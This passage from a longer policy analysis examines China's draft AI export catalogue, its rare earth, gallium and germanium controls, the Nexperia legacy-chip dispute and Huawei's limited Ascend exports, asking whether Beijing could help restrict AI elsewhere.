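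In the third case, a Chinese cloud company builds a computing centre in Malaysia. The accelerators are products, so the catalogue does not cover them. The technology for linking them into a large cluster may be restricted, but MOFCOM would license it automatically if the company built and ran the centre itself. The company could also move a restricted model to its own cloud there under an eased licence. If it designed the cluster for a Malaysian owner and handed over the technology, it would probably need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse.

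| What the company does | Treatment under the draft | Can officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a restricted model's weights | Automatic licence | Hardly |
| Sells online access to the model | No licence | Not under the catalogue |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available | Hardly |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | Yes |
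| Builds and runs its own computing centre abroad | Automatic licence | Hardly |
| Has a foreign factory make its chips | Automatic licence | Hardly |
| Sells a restricted chip design to a foreign company | Ordinary licence | Yes |
| Sells finished accelerators | Outside the catalogue | Not under the catalogue |

Under the rules in the table, a company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but only an automatic licence to release the same model to everyone in the world, including that bank. A government worried mainly about dangerous users would more likely put the stricter requirement on public release, because it can vet one bank but not everyone who downloads a model. The rule makes more sense as commercial policy, since publishing a model wins users for Chinese technology everywhere, while a private transfer may give one foreign company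 an advantage that it can build on.

MOFCOM's approach to foreign chip factories changed considerably after July. It had asked whether to bar them from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. Xinhua reported that the draft instead lists having chips made abroad among the activities that get easier licences. A ban would have hurt Chinese designers, because China's own factories are years behind TSMC. The draft also backs away from the reported idea of stopping foreigners from downloading the best weights. MOFCOM says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and it seems to have listened to them on these two points.

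### The case that Beijing is guarding know-how

The *Financial Times* described the July proposals as a way to keep strategic technologies from moving overseas or falling under Western ownership. Ownership is also prominent in the October announcement, which requires a company to register when a foreign party takes control of a listed technology, even if no file leaves the country. This requirement does nothing about hackers or terrorists, but it gives MOFCOM early notice of a foreign takeover.

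According to FDD, Chinese authorities were investigating whether Manus, an AI startup with ties to Meta, had broken export control law when it tried to leave China.

The choice of thresholds is further evidence that China is protecting a competitive lead rather than containing dangerous capabilities. A model in the world's top ten needs a licence, but it may not need one if it falls to eleventh, even though its capabilities haven't changed. MOFCOM also says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a lead, which loses its value when others catch up, but most dangerous capabilities would still be dangerous. One could reply that there is also less safety reason to withhold a model once foreigners can get an equally good one elsewhere.

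The restrictions on solar technology are harder to explain as a safety measure. MOFCOM cites the technology's use in defence, spacecraft and drones. But one restricted item is engineering technology for polysilicon lines that produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year. That threshold measures industrial scale, and a foreign army could still buy the finished panels.

Chinese commentators are fairly open about this motive. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the party-owned Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts on preventing "the outflow of core technologies". Cui Fan, a trade professor, complains that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and says the catalogue can stop them from "cherry-picking" China's best work.

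### The case that Beijing fears misuse

In explaining the export controls, MOFCOM's spokesperson first said that AI able to write and alter malicious code by itself could attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger China and humanity in general if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. Resolution 1540 addresses a similar concern about non-state actors obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The spokesperson added that the restrictions should keep AI under human control.

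Official statements of this kind are weak evidence on their own, but other evidence supports this one. MOFCOM put the malware technology in the prohibited class, where no licence is available. It did the same with techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and for enhancing them by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cultures, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. China has no obvious export business to protect in either field. Commercial rivalry explains the pathogen ban much less well than it explains the licence requirement for polysilicon plants.

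The timing also fits this explanation. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos and its publicly released sibling Fable, then lifted the restrictions after about three weeks. The Reuters report on MOFCOM's talks followed within weeks. By then Z.ai had released products with capabilities similar to Mythos's, so the danger no longer came only from American models.

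The alarm also led state-aligned cybersecurity firms to call for Chinese laboratories to build models of the same class. So Beijing may want to keep such systems from others while acquiring them itself, as the nuclear powers have done with nuclear weapons for decades.

The effect of the ban on malware technology depends on how MOFCOM interprets it. If it covers only systems built for attack, it would affect few companies, because they do not sell such systems openly. But the models that worried both governments are general-purpose models that are very good at hacking. If MOFCOM counted those as malware technology, it would have to stop Chinese laboratories from publishing much of their best work. The promise of automatic licences for open source suggests that MOFCOM will interpret the ban narrowly.

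AI that finds vulnerabilities is only restricted, presumably because defenders use it to repair their own software. The spokesperson did not exclude it when promising easier licences for open-source AI, so a laboratory might be able to publish a strong vulnerability finder after little more than filing a form. If the final catalogue closed that route, it would be good evidence that MOFCOM is very concerned about misuse.

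The third purpose of the rules on training data is to protect government secrets. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so exporting one trained on secret government records could expose those records. Beijing would want to prevent that even if it had no commercial rivals and no fear of malware.

Both motives seem real. Fear of misuse best explains a few of the draft's outright bans, while protection of know-how explains more of the licensing rules, including those that would affect ordinary companies most.

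### What a joint restriction could build on

Beijing has accepted in a formal proposal that some AI should not leave the country. MOFCOM also told reporters that countries should respond together to the risks of AI "proliferation and loss of control". An American negotiator could reasonably quote that statement to Beijing. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher, told Global Times that the AI listings are a new measure against proliferation.

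China is also developing some of what it would need to impose matching controls. MOFCOM has a list with technical thresholds, and companies must now tell the ministry who is receiving the technology, where, and for what purpose. Officials could use that information to quietly block exports to one country while approving them to another.

But the draft names no target country, and MOFCOM stresses that it is not aimed at any state or company. That is normal for a Chinese export rule and leaves officials free to decide case by case. It also means Beijing has not yet said that a particular government should be denied AI, which Washington would need it to say.

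In the draft, however, MOFCOM also promises extra support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when the purpose is capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making. A founding member that Washington wanted to restrict, such as Russia, might therefore get Chinese export licences more easily than a non-member.

The catalogue would change almost nothing for the refused buyer in the earlier example. That country could still buy its 100,000 Ascends, because they are products. It could also use the best Chinese models online and download whatever Chinese laboratories publish. It might have trouble buying a chip design or getting a private copy of a restricted model, but neither the design nor the model would do much to replace the missing Nvidia chips.

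The draft catalogue also applies only when technology leaves China, so it apparently would not cover a Malaysian company later passing a Chinese model to someone in another country. Beijing's 2025 rare earth rules, by contrast, did claim authority over some trade between other countries. To make the catalogue useful for joint enforcement, MOFCOM would have to add conditions on resale, and someone would have to check compliance.

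The malware ban would be the easiest place to begin. The United States and China both acted against AI hacking tools in 2026, each for reasons that did not depend on trusting the other. If they agreed on a definition of a prohibited system, each could enforce it against its own companies without naming a third country. The hard part would be agreeing whether to include general models.

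## Could China use rare earths, gallium and germanium to restrict AI elsewhere?

Rare earths are 17 metals used mainly in magnets. Under the rare earth rule that China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced in October 2025, a company in Germany would need a Chinese licence to sell certain magnets to a company in South Korea. MOFCOM would also examine sales that might help someone make advanced chips or military AI. Since 2023 China has also controlled exports of gallium and germanium, two minor metals used in lasers, power electronics and optical fibre.

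Beijing has suspended the strictest of these measures under a truce with Washington, most recently until January 2027. If Beijing enforced them fully, they would hurt chipmakers, most of which operate in economies aligned with the United States, but would have little effect on a country that buys finished accelerators.

### Where the metals enter the AI supply

The silicon processor in an AI accelerator contains hardly any rare earths, gallium or germanium. These metals matter more for the equipment around the processor and for the factories that make the processor.

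Engineers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that switch faster or withstand higher voltages than silicon. Gallium arsenide is used in lasers, including some that send data between computers, and gallium nitride is used in compact power converters. Integrated circuits, whose uses include high-performance computers, account for 73% of American gallium consumption, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary. Data centres' demand for gallium could reach 10% of today's supply by 2030, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

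Cable makers add germanium to the glass core of optical fibres to keep the light inside, and data centres use a lot of this cable. Chip factories also use germane, a gas that contains germanium, to lay down thin layers in some transistors. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) ranks fibre first among American uses, infrared lenses second, and semiconductors and solar cells third.

Rare earth magnets are very strong for their size. Chipmaking machines use them in the motors that position silicon wafers, and disk drives and cooling equipment contain them too. Some chip factories also use rare earths in sputtering targets, which are slabs of metal that a machine bombards with charged particles. This knocks off atoms, which settle on the wafer as a thin film.

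China's share of production varies by stage. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. Its share of magnet production is much higher, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). The refining figure in the table below comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The germanium figure comes from *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Indian think tank Takshashila. It is the least certain figure because most germanium producers do not publish their output.

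| Stage | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Gallium, new production | 99% (2025) |
| Germanium, production | About 60% |
| Rare earths, mining | 69% (2025) |
| Rare earths, refining | 85% (2025) |
| Rare earth permanent magnets | 94% (2024) |

Gallium is produced only as a by-product, mainly by aluminium refineries that recover it from bauxite. Most refineries outside China don't recover it because it would earn them so little. The United States used 19,000 kilograms in 2025, worth about $11 million at the average import price of $580 a kilogram, or the price of 275 Nvidia accelerators. Chipmakers could easily pay ten times as much if gallium were still available.

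### Announcement 61, clause by clause

The October 2025 rule is Announcement No. 61 from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated it as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). The rule has eight clauses, a list of goods and a form that sellers must pass on to buyers.

Clause 1 applies to companies and people outside mainland China, including those in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They need a licence from MOFCOM before they export any of three groups of goods to another place outside the mainland:

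1. magnets, sputtering targets and magnet-containing parts made abroad, if the listed Chinese rare earths in them account for at least 0.1% of their value
2. listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths or for making magnets
3. listed goods that come from China, with no minimum share of value

In the original Chinese, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025) puts goods in the second group if they depend on Chinese technology, whether or not they contain Chinese rare earths. CSET's English translation makes the group sound narrower, as if the goods also had to contain Chinese rare earths. *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, interprets the clause the same way as the original. A refinery in Australia could therefore need Beijing's permission to export dysprosium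 from Australian ore if it had separated the metal with a Chinese process. Many companies building new plants outside China would be tempted to use Chinese processes, since China has most of the experience.

Clauses 2 and 3 list the applications MOFCOM will normally refuse. These include applications for sales to foreign armed forces, to companies on two Chinese control lists and to subsidiaries at least 50% owned by such a company. They also include applications for uses connected with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or improving "potential military capabilities". Washington had introduced a similar 50% ownership rule ten days earlier, and Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the Chinese rule as an apparent direct response.

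Clause 4 is the one that mentions AI. MOFCOM will decide case by case when someone wants the goods for:

- developing or making logic chips (processors) at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for such chips
- research and development of AI with potential military uses

Nvidia's and Huawei's accelerators are both well inside the 14-nanometre limit. The layer count refers to flash memory, which is used for long-term storage, so it would not cover high-bandwidth memory, which stacks only about a dozen chips.

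The clauses overlap. MOFCOM could treat AI research for an army as potentially military AI under clause 4, which calls for case-by-case review, or as improving military capabilities under clause 3, which carries a presumption of refusal. Officials would therefore have a lot of freedom to favour one country's laboratory over another's.

The remaining clauses are mostly procedural. Clause 5 exempts emergency medical and disaster aid, though the exporter must notify MOFCOM within ten working days. Clause 6 covers applications and makes only the Chinese version of the documents definitive. Clause 7 requires every seller, including resellers, to give the buyer a declaration of how much controlled Chinese material the goods contain. Clause 8 sets the starting dates.

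Jones Day traces Announcement 61's legal basis to Article 49 of China's 2024 regulations on dual-use items. That article lets MOFCOM require licences for foreign companies' sales to particular countries, organisations or individuals. Announcement 61 names no country, but Beijing could use the same article to write a rule that names one.

### What the 0.1% covers

An AI accelerator would not need a Chinese licence, because chips are not on the list. They appear only in clause 4, as something a buyer might make with a listed magnet or target. CSET's introduction to the translation could suggest otherwise, because it mentions "semiconductor- and AI-related devices and components".

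The list includes samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium (which help them withstand heat), and "parts, components, and modules" containing such magnets. Neodymium magnets without terbium or dysprosium are not on the list. The list also includes several kinds of sputtering target, but MOFCOM did not extend the control to products made with them, so a chip coated with metal from a listed target is not covered.

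The table below follows one magnet into a chipmaking machine. A $50 magnet contains $2 of Chinese dysprosium. Four magnets go into a motor, two motors into a positioning module and 100 motors into the whole machine. The values are illustrative except the accelerator's, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Product made outside China | Value | Listed Chinese rare earths | Share of value | Licence needed? |
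|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $50 | $2 | 4% | Yes |
| Motor | $2,000 | $8 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Positioning module | $30,000 | $16 | 0.05% | No |
| Chipmaking machine | $20 million | $800 | 0.004% | No |
| AI accelerator | $40,000 | None | 0% | No |

The share shrinks at each stage because the product's total value rises faster than the value of the dysprosium in it. The rule therefore affects early sales in the supply chain, such as a Japanese magnet maker supplying a Dutch motor factory, but mostly doesn't cover finished machines. A replacement motor shipped to a chip factory in Taiwan would still need a licence, so the factory could struggle to maintain its machines even if it had no trouble buying new ones.

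Cars are a useful check on this because they contain far more magnet material than computers. According to the IEA's 2026 outlook on critical minerals, tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. Tripling a price adds twice the original cost, so all the rare earths in a car must make up about 0.05% of its value. An average car would therefore fall below the threshold even if cars were on the list.

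A passage in MOFCOM's declaration form makes the boundary less clear. It warns buyers that something they build from a controlled part also comes under the rule if it "can be used independently" and Chinese rare earths exceed 0.1% of its value. This could extend the control to cheap finished goods with big magnets, such as loudspeakers or small drones. MOFCOM had excluded motors, speakers and headphones from an earlier set of rare earth controls, according to the data company Shanghai Metals Market's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025). Announcement 61 contains no such exclusion. Accelerators would fall outside the rule even on the broad interpretation, because reaching the threshold would take $40 worth of dysprosium or terbium, far more than one contains.

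The 2025 IEA commentary also overstates the rule's reach when it describes foreign-made goods as needing licences "even if they are traded domestically". Clause 1 requires a licence only for exports. A sale between two American companies inside the United States would not need one, although the declaration would presumably have to accompany the goods.

### Two suspensions that expire in January

The 0.1% threshold has never been in force. The control on goods of Chinese origin began on October 9, 2025, and the rest of clause 1 was due to follow on December 1. But after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the whole announcement from November 7, 2025 to November 10, 2026, according to Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*. On November 9, 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. It gave no reason, but it was negotiating a longer trade deal with Washington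 at the time, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

China began to require licences for gallium and germanium exports to all countries in August 2023, then banned sales to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025, it suspended the ban for a year. On November 24, 2026, MOFCOM extended this suspension too, from November 28, 2026 to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

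American military users still cannot buy any Chinese dual-use goods, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Gallium and germanium exporters still need licences. Exporters of the seven rare earths that China first restricted in April 2025 also need them, although Johnston notes that MOFCOM has issued general licences to selected companies. Beijing could therefore refuse a particular foreign buyer without reviving either of the suspended measures.

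Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the latest extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". It also keeps the threat of renewed controls close, since both suspensions now last two months instead of a year. China is using these controls to bargain with the United States, and American negotiators want them removed. The negotiators would find it awkward to ask Beijing to keep the same controls ready for use against another country.

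### A modelled ban on gallium and germanium

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimated the damage from a complete halt in Chinese exports, shortly before China banned exports to the United States. Its model first calculates how much metal the rest of the world would have left, and at what price, and then what the shortage would do to American industry.

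The first step depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. For gallium, USGS estimated the elasticity of demand at −0.53, so a 1% rise in price reduces demand by about 0.5%. USGS subtracted China's net exports, 159 tonnes in 2022, from supply and allowed for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere. It then calculated the price at which demand would match the remaining supply.

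That price was 2.58 times the old one. In the model, the fraction of demand that remains equals the price ratio raised to the power of the elasticity, which gives 2.58^−0.53 ≈ 0.605, so buyers outside China get 39.5% less gallium. The price of germanium rises by only 26% and the quantity falls by 5.5%, because other countries have more capacity and larger stocks. Those stocks alone could make up for the loss of 58% of China's exports.

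For the second step, USGS used input-output tables, which show what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. It then calculated the pattern of production closest to normal that the reduced supply would allow. Only part of the semiconductor industry uses gallium, so in the model that part could shrink without directly affecting silicon chips.

Halting supplies of both metals for a year would reduce US gross domestic product by an estimated $3.4 billion, with a range from $1.7 billion to $9 billion. Gallium would account for $3.1 billion of that, or about 0.013% of the economy. Nearly half of the gallium loss would be in semiconductor manufacturing. Higher prices would cause only 6% of it, and the rest would come from devices that companies could no longer make. The loss would be large relative to the small gallium trade because a missing gram can hold up a product worth thousands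 of times as much.

The IEA's figure for rare earths is much larger. Its 2026 outlook estimates that full implementation of the October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of output that depends on rare earths, assuming no company finds another supplier and MOFCOM grants no licences. The USGS figure is an estimated loss after the economy adjusts, so comparing the two is little help in judging which metals matter more.

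The USGS model also assumes that the United States would lose the same share of its supply as every other country outside China. China's actual ban applied only to the United States, whose companies could still buy from other countries.

### What the actual ban did

Takshashila examined American consumption, suppliers and prices between 2023 and 2025, and concluded that China raised costs but failed to gain lasting leverage. The table gives the main figures from Schnebele and Tolcin. The 2025 figures are estimates.

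| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Gallium import price ($ per kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
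| Germanium metal price in Europe ($ per kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

US gallium consumption in 2025 was only 4% below its 2022 level, even though China's ban was in force for most of the year. Wafer imports collapsed, but American companies bought more than twice as much gallium metal as the year before and made more of the wafers themselves. Canada, Japan and Germany became the main suppliers of the metal. China's share of US gallium metal imports had already fallen from 55% in 2016–2019 to 21% in 2019–2022, so much of the shift away from China came before the controls.

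The case is weaker for germanium. American users may well have had enough, but the data don't establish it. USGS no longer publishes American consumption figures, so Takshashila infers consumption from trade, recycling and probable stockpiles. Imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide rose. Takshashila takes the rise as a sign that users coped, while Tolcin thinks buyers were probably buying early to avoid possible tariffs on Canadian goods.

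The United States may also have kept relying on Chinese gallium to some extent. Germany stopped producing new gallium in 2016, and Japan makes about 3,000 kilograms a year. Some of the gallium American companies bought came from recycled scrap, but much of the rest was probably produced in China and refined in another country. Pillsbury points out that the 2024 ban made people anywhere liable for passing Chinese-origin goods to Americans. Either this did not stop resellers, or they found enough gallium outside China.

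Takshashila concludes that a ban on a single country leaks through third countries, the same problem Washington has with Nvidia chips. China can reduce the leakage by selling less to everyone, as it seems to have done with germanium. It exported 7,520 kilograms in the first nine months of 2025, down from 36,656 in the same months of 2023. Russia was the largest buyer, with 28%. By April 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook, so companies in countries that had no part in the dispute were also paying more.

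### Which countries would feel it

The refused buyer in the earlier example has no chip industry, so it would lose no computing power if China stopped selling it gallium, germanium and rare earths. The metals are already inside the servers it buys, or were used up in a factory in Taiwan.

Beijing could still use the metals to apply general economic pressure. After it restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers outside China had to cut production or close plants for a time, according to the IEA commentary. A country that assembles cars or electric motors might give up some accelerators to keep those factories running. But Pakistan would have much less to lose than Germany or Japan. Russia makes its own gallium, and Malaysia is the second-largest refiner of magnet rare earths, though far behind China. Withholding older chips, as China did in its dispute with the Netherlands over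 the chipmaker Nexperia, would affect more of the likely targets.

The other option is to put conditions on chipmakers. When a company applied for magnets to use in chipmaking equipment, MOFCOM could ask which factory would get the machine and require a promise that the factory's chips would not go to the restricted country. TSMC and its suppliers would take such a condition seriously. But the United States can already forbid TSMC and Nvidia to sell to that country, so China's condition would add little if the two governments agreed on the target. If they disagreed, China would have a say over where Taiwanese and South Korean factories may sell their chips, which the United States would hardly accept.

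Clause 4 would apply most directly to a country trying to build its own advanced chip factory. That country would need magnets, targets and spare motors for years. It would also need machines, either from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, whose governments could block the sale, or from China, which could block it without any rule about magnets.

For a joint restriction on AI, the legal design of Announcement 61 would probably be more useful than the minerals. Under Article 49, MOFCOM could impose a resale condition on dual-use goods, which its draft AI catalogue lacks. It could replace the list of magnets with a list of accelerators and require each seller to pass on a declaration naming the countries that may not receive them. A Malaysian data centre would then need Beijing's permission to resell Ascend accelerators. The gallium ban suggests that some sellers would evade such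 a rule, but accelerators should be easier to trace than metal, which can be melted down to hide its origin.

### How long the advantage lasts

Takshashila distinguishes monopolies based on skill from those based on price. Few companies could copy ASML's lithography machines at any price, so controls on them are fairly effective. Other countries know how to extract gallium but cannot match Chinese prices, so a long ban makes their projects profitable. Schnebele lists new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. China could ruin these new producers by flooding the market with cheap metal, but it would have to end the restriction to do so.

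This understates the technical difficulty. The IEA's 2026 outlook finds that only one or two specialised companies supply the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for an important step in making heat-resistant magnets, and its reported costs are more than ten times as high. Refineries outside the dominant supplier country also cost about 50% more to run.

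China's share of rare earth refining has nevertheless also fallen, from over 90% in 2023 to 85%, and the IEA expects it to reach 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Magnet production will take longer to diversify. By 2035, planned magnet plants outside China will be able to use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are likely to produce. The IEA estimates that a diversified magnet supply would need about $60 billion of investment over ten years. Governments could afford that, but they would have to stay worried enough about relying on China to pay for it.

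Every new restriction helps keep foreign buyers worried about their supply. If Beijing cut off a third country as a favour to Washington, car and chip companies everywhere would have another reason to sign contracts with Australian mines and American refineries. China would give up some of its leverage in future disputes, including with the United States, to put pressure on a country that may not buy much of these metals.

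## What could China do with legacy chips and its own AI chips?

China could withhold two kinds of chip from other countries. Its factories make about a third of the world's legacy chips, the older and simpler ones used in cars, appliances and power equipment. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are the main alternative for countries that cannot buy from Nvidia.

Beijing cut off a supply of legacy chips in October 2025, during a dispute with the Netherlands, and carmakers as far away as Japan soon ran short. Only a cutoff of AI chips would affect another country's AI much, but Beijing has less to cut off there because Huawei has barely begun to sell them abroad.

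### What legacy chips do, and how many China makes

Legacy chips are usually defined as those made with manufacturing processes of 28 nanometres or above. They include microcontrollers, which are small computers that run a single device, and much simpler parts that only switch or regulate a current. In a car, they control the headlights, airbags and engine.

AI servers need legacy chips too. Accelerators run on roughly one volt, while the server's power supply delivers 12 or 48, so rows of small power chips beside each accelerator step the voltage down. Another chip monitors temperatures and controls the fans. The power supply uses diodes and transistors to turn alternating current from the grid into direct current. These parts are a tiny part of a server's price, but the manufacturer cannot ship the server without them.

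China's share of legacy production rose from 17% in 2015 to about 31% at the end of 2023, according to Rhodium Group's study *Thin Ice*. The study cites a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce that China will have 39% of world capacity by 2027. If the share has risen steadily from 31% toward 39%, it is now roughly 37%. Chinese companies also planned more new capacity than the rest of the world combined.

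The share overstates how much Beijing could withhold. Many of these chips go into products that factories in China assemble, and China largely depends on foreign suppliers for car microcontrollers. Microcontrollers are the hardest legacy chips to replace, because each runs its maker's own software. China is stronger in power chips and other simple parts, but Rhodium Group points out that buyers can, in theory, switch suppliers of those much more easily.

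Over time, though, buyers may have fewer suppliers to switch to. Chinese chipmakers have won customers by charging less, and foreign competitors reportedly cut their own prices by 10–30% in response. Some Taiwanese companies were reportedly leaving parts of the market.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned it since 2018. Nexperia prints circuits on silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged and tested about 70% of its finished products in 2025. China could therefore block exports of chips whose circuits were printed in Germany.

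The United States put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024, and on September 29, 2025 it extended such restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The next day, the Dutch government placed Nexperia under temporary state control using the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used law that lets the economics ministry block or reverse a company's decisions. Dutch authorities also suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive.

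The Dutch government said it was protecting the country's economic security, not acting under foreign pressure. Dutch intelligence had suggested that Nexperia was moving sensitive operations out of Europe despite earlier assurances, according to *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (Chin, 2025).

On October 4, MOFCOM prohibited Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. The Dutch government announced its own order only in mid-October.

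Hazarika (2025), writing for the car-market analysts S&P Global Mobility on October 23, expected parts already in stock to soften the shortage. Nexperia had only about 5% of the market for such car parts by value, and Infineon, STMicroelectronics and several others sold equivalents. But its share by number of chips was much higher, and many cars contained hundreds of its chips. A supplier that switches to another company's transistor must also retest and reapprove the whole control unit, which Chin says normally takes months.

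Within days, factories in Germany and Central Europe were running short of chips, and some production lines slowed or stopped. Some companies bought wafers directly from Hamburg and paid other firms to package them. According to The Japan Times, Nissan and Honda cut production and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours because they lacked chips that sell for fractions of a penny.

In November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its order, and China lifted the block at around the same time. Car production resumed, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. Managers appointed by a Dutch court still run the company, and the two sides have spent 2026 suing each other.

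Wingtech is demanding 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" on behalf of the Dutch, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). A Dongguan court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets in the case, as Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) reported.

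In a $2 billion lawsuit in Amsterdam, Nexperia accuses Wingtech, Zhang and two Nexperia companies in China of building a rival supply chain there, which Wingtech denies, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). In mid-November an Amsterdam court put further limits on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia. By then Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% since January, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

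### What the block achieved

MOFCOM imposed the block in four days without a new law, and it affected factories within weeks. The Dutch then suspended their order, which was at least part of what Beijing wanted. The block may not have been the only reason, because Washington and Beijing were settling a wider trade dispute in the same weeks.

The Nexperia restriction was much less precise. MOFCOM named a single company, but it could not control where the shortage would appear, because Nexperia's parts reach carmakers through distributors and several layers of suppliers. Much of the harm fell on companies in Japan and Germany, although Beijing's dispute was with the Dutch government.

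A shortage of such cheap parts can do a lot of damage. Suppose a country assembles 500,000 cars a year, worth $20,000 each, and every car contains 300 Nexperia parts that cost half a cent each. The parts cost $750,000 a year, and the cars are worth $10 billion. Going a week without about $14,000 worth of parts would hold up nearly $200 million worth of cars.

A longer block on chip exports to one country would leak through resellers, as the gallium ban apparently did. A carmaker could pay resellers 50 times the normal price and add only about $75 to the cost of a car. Rationing exports to neighbouring countries too would reduce the leak but harm those countries as well.

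A second block on the same plant would probably achieve less. Nexperia's Chinese arm began looking for other sources of transistor wafers in late 2025 and has since resumed work at Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). European customers have the same incentive to find packaging outside China. Few companies had prepared for a political cut-off before 2025, but they now have a clear example of one.

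### How many Ascends leave China

As of late August 2026, Huawei had no confirmed exports of Ascend chips, though it had been trying for more than a year, according to Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. In 2025, it offered customers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf only about 2,000 chips of its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the best one.

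Huawei's bid in Egypt involved better chips but was no larger. It offered the Egyptian government 1,408 chips from its newest 950 series for training models, and 600 more, either new or older ones, for running them. Stan estimates that all 2,008 would match the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Epoch AI's averages give a similar result, with 2,008 Ascends equivalent to about 1,200 H100s, or 300 of the Nvidia chips sold in 2026.

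The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on September 1. Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). If Egypt spent half that money on accelerators at $40,000 each, it would get about 40 times the computing power Huawei had offered. A smaller Huawei project could still go ahead alongside it.

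Huawei is also considering Ascend data centres in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Smaller Chinese designers may sell some accelerators abroad too, but they produce far fewer than Huawei, so they are unlikely to add much to China's exports.

Rental may grow faster than sales. Huawei opened its 950 clusters to foreign customers two months after Chinese ones. According to TechNode, Huawei says a cluster can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a fault within ten minutes. Those figures matter to foreign laboratories because a long training run on thousands of chips will almost certainly suffer hardware failures. Rental also has an advantage for Beijing, because Huawei can close a customer's account but cannot take back a chip it has sold.

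Demand in China explains much of the shortage abroad. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascends in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times the Egyptian offer. Huawei recently raised the price of DeepSeek's chosen chip by 60%, citing a tight supply of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

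Even DeepSeek still trains its models largely on Nvidia chips, though it uses Chinese chips more for running them. A foreign buyer would probably also do best to use Huawei's Ascend chips for running models. It could download a Chinese model for free and run it on Ascends, so refusing to supply the chips would mainly limit how many people it could serve.

### The Malaysian plans

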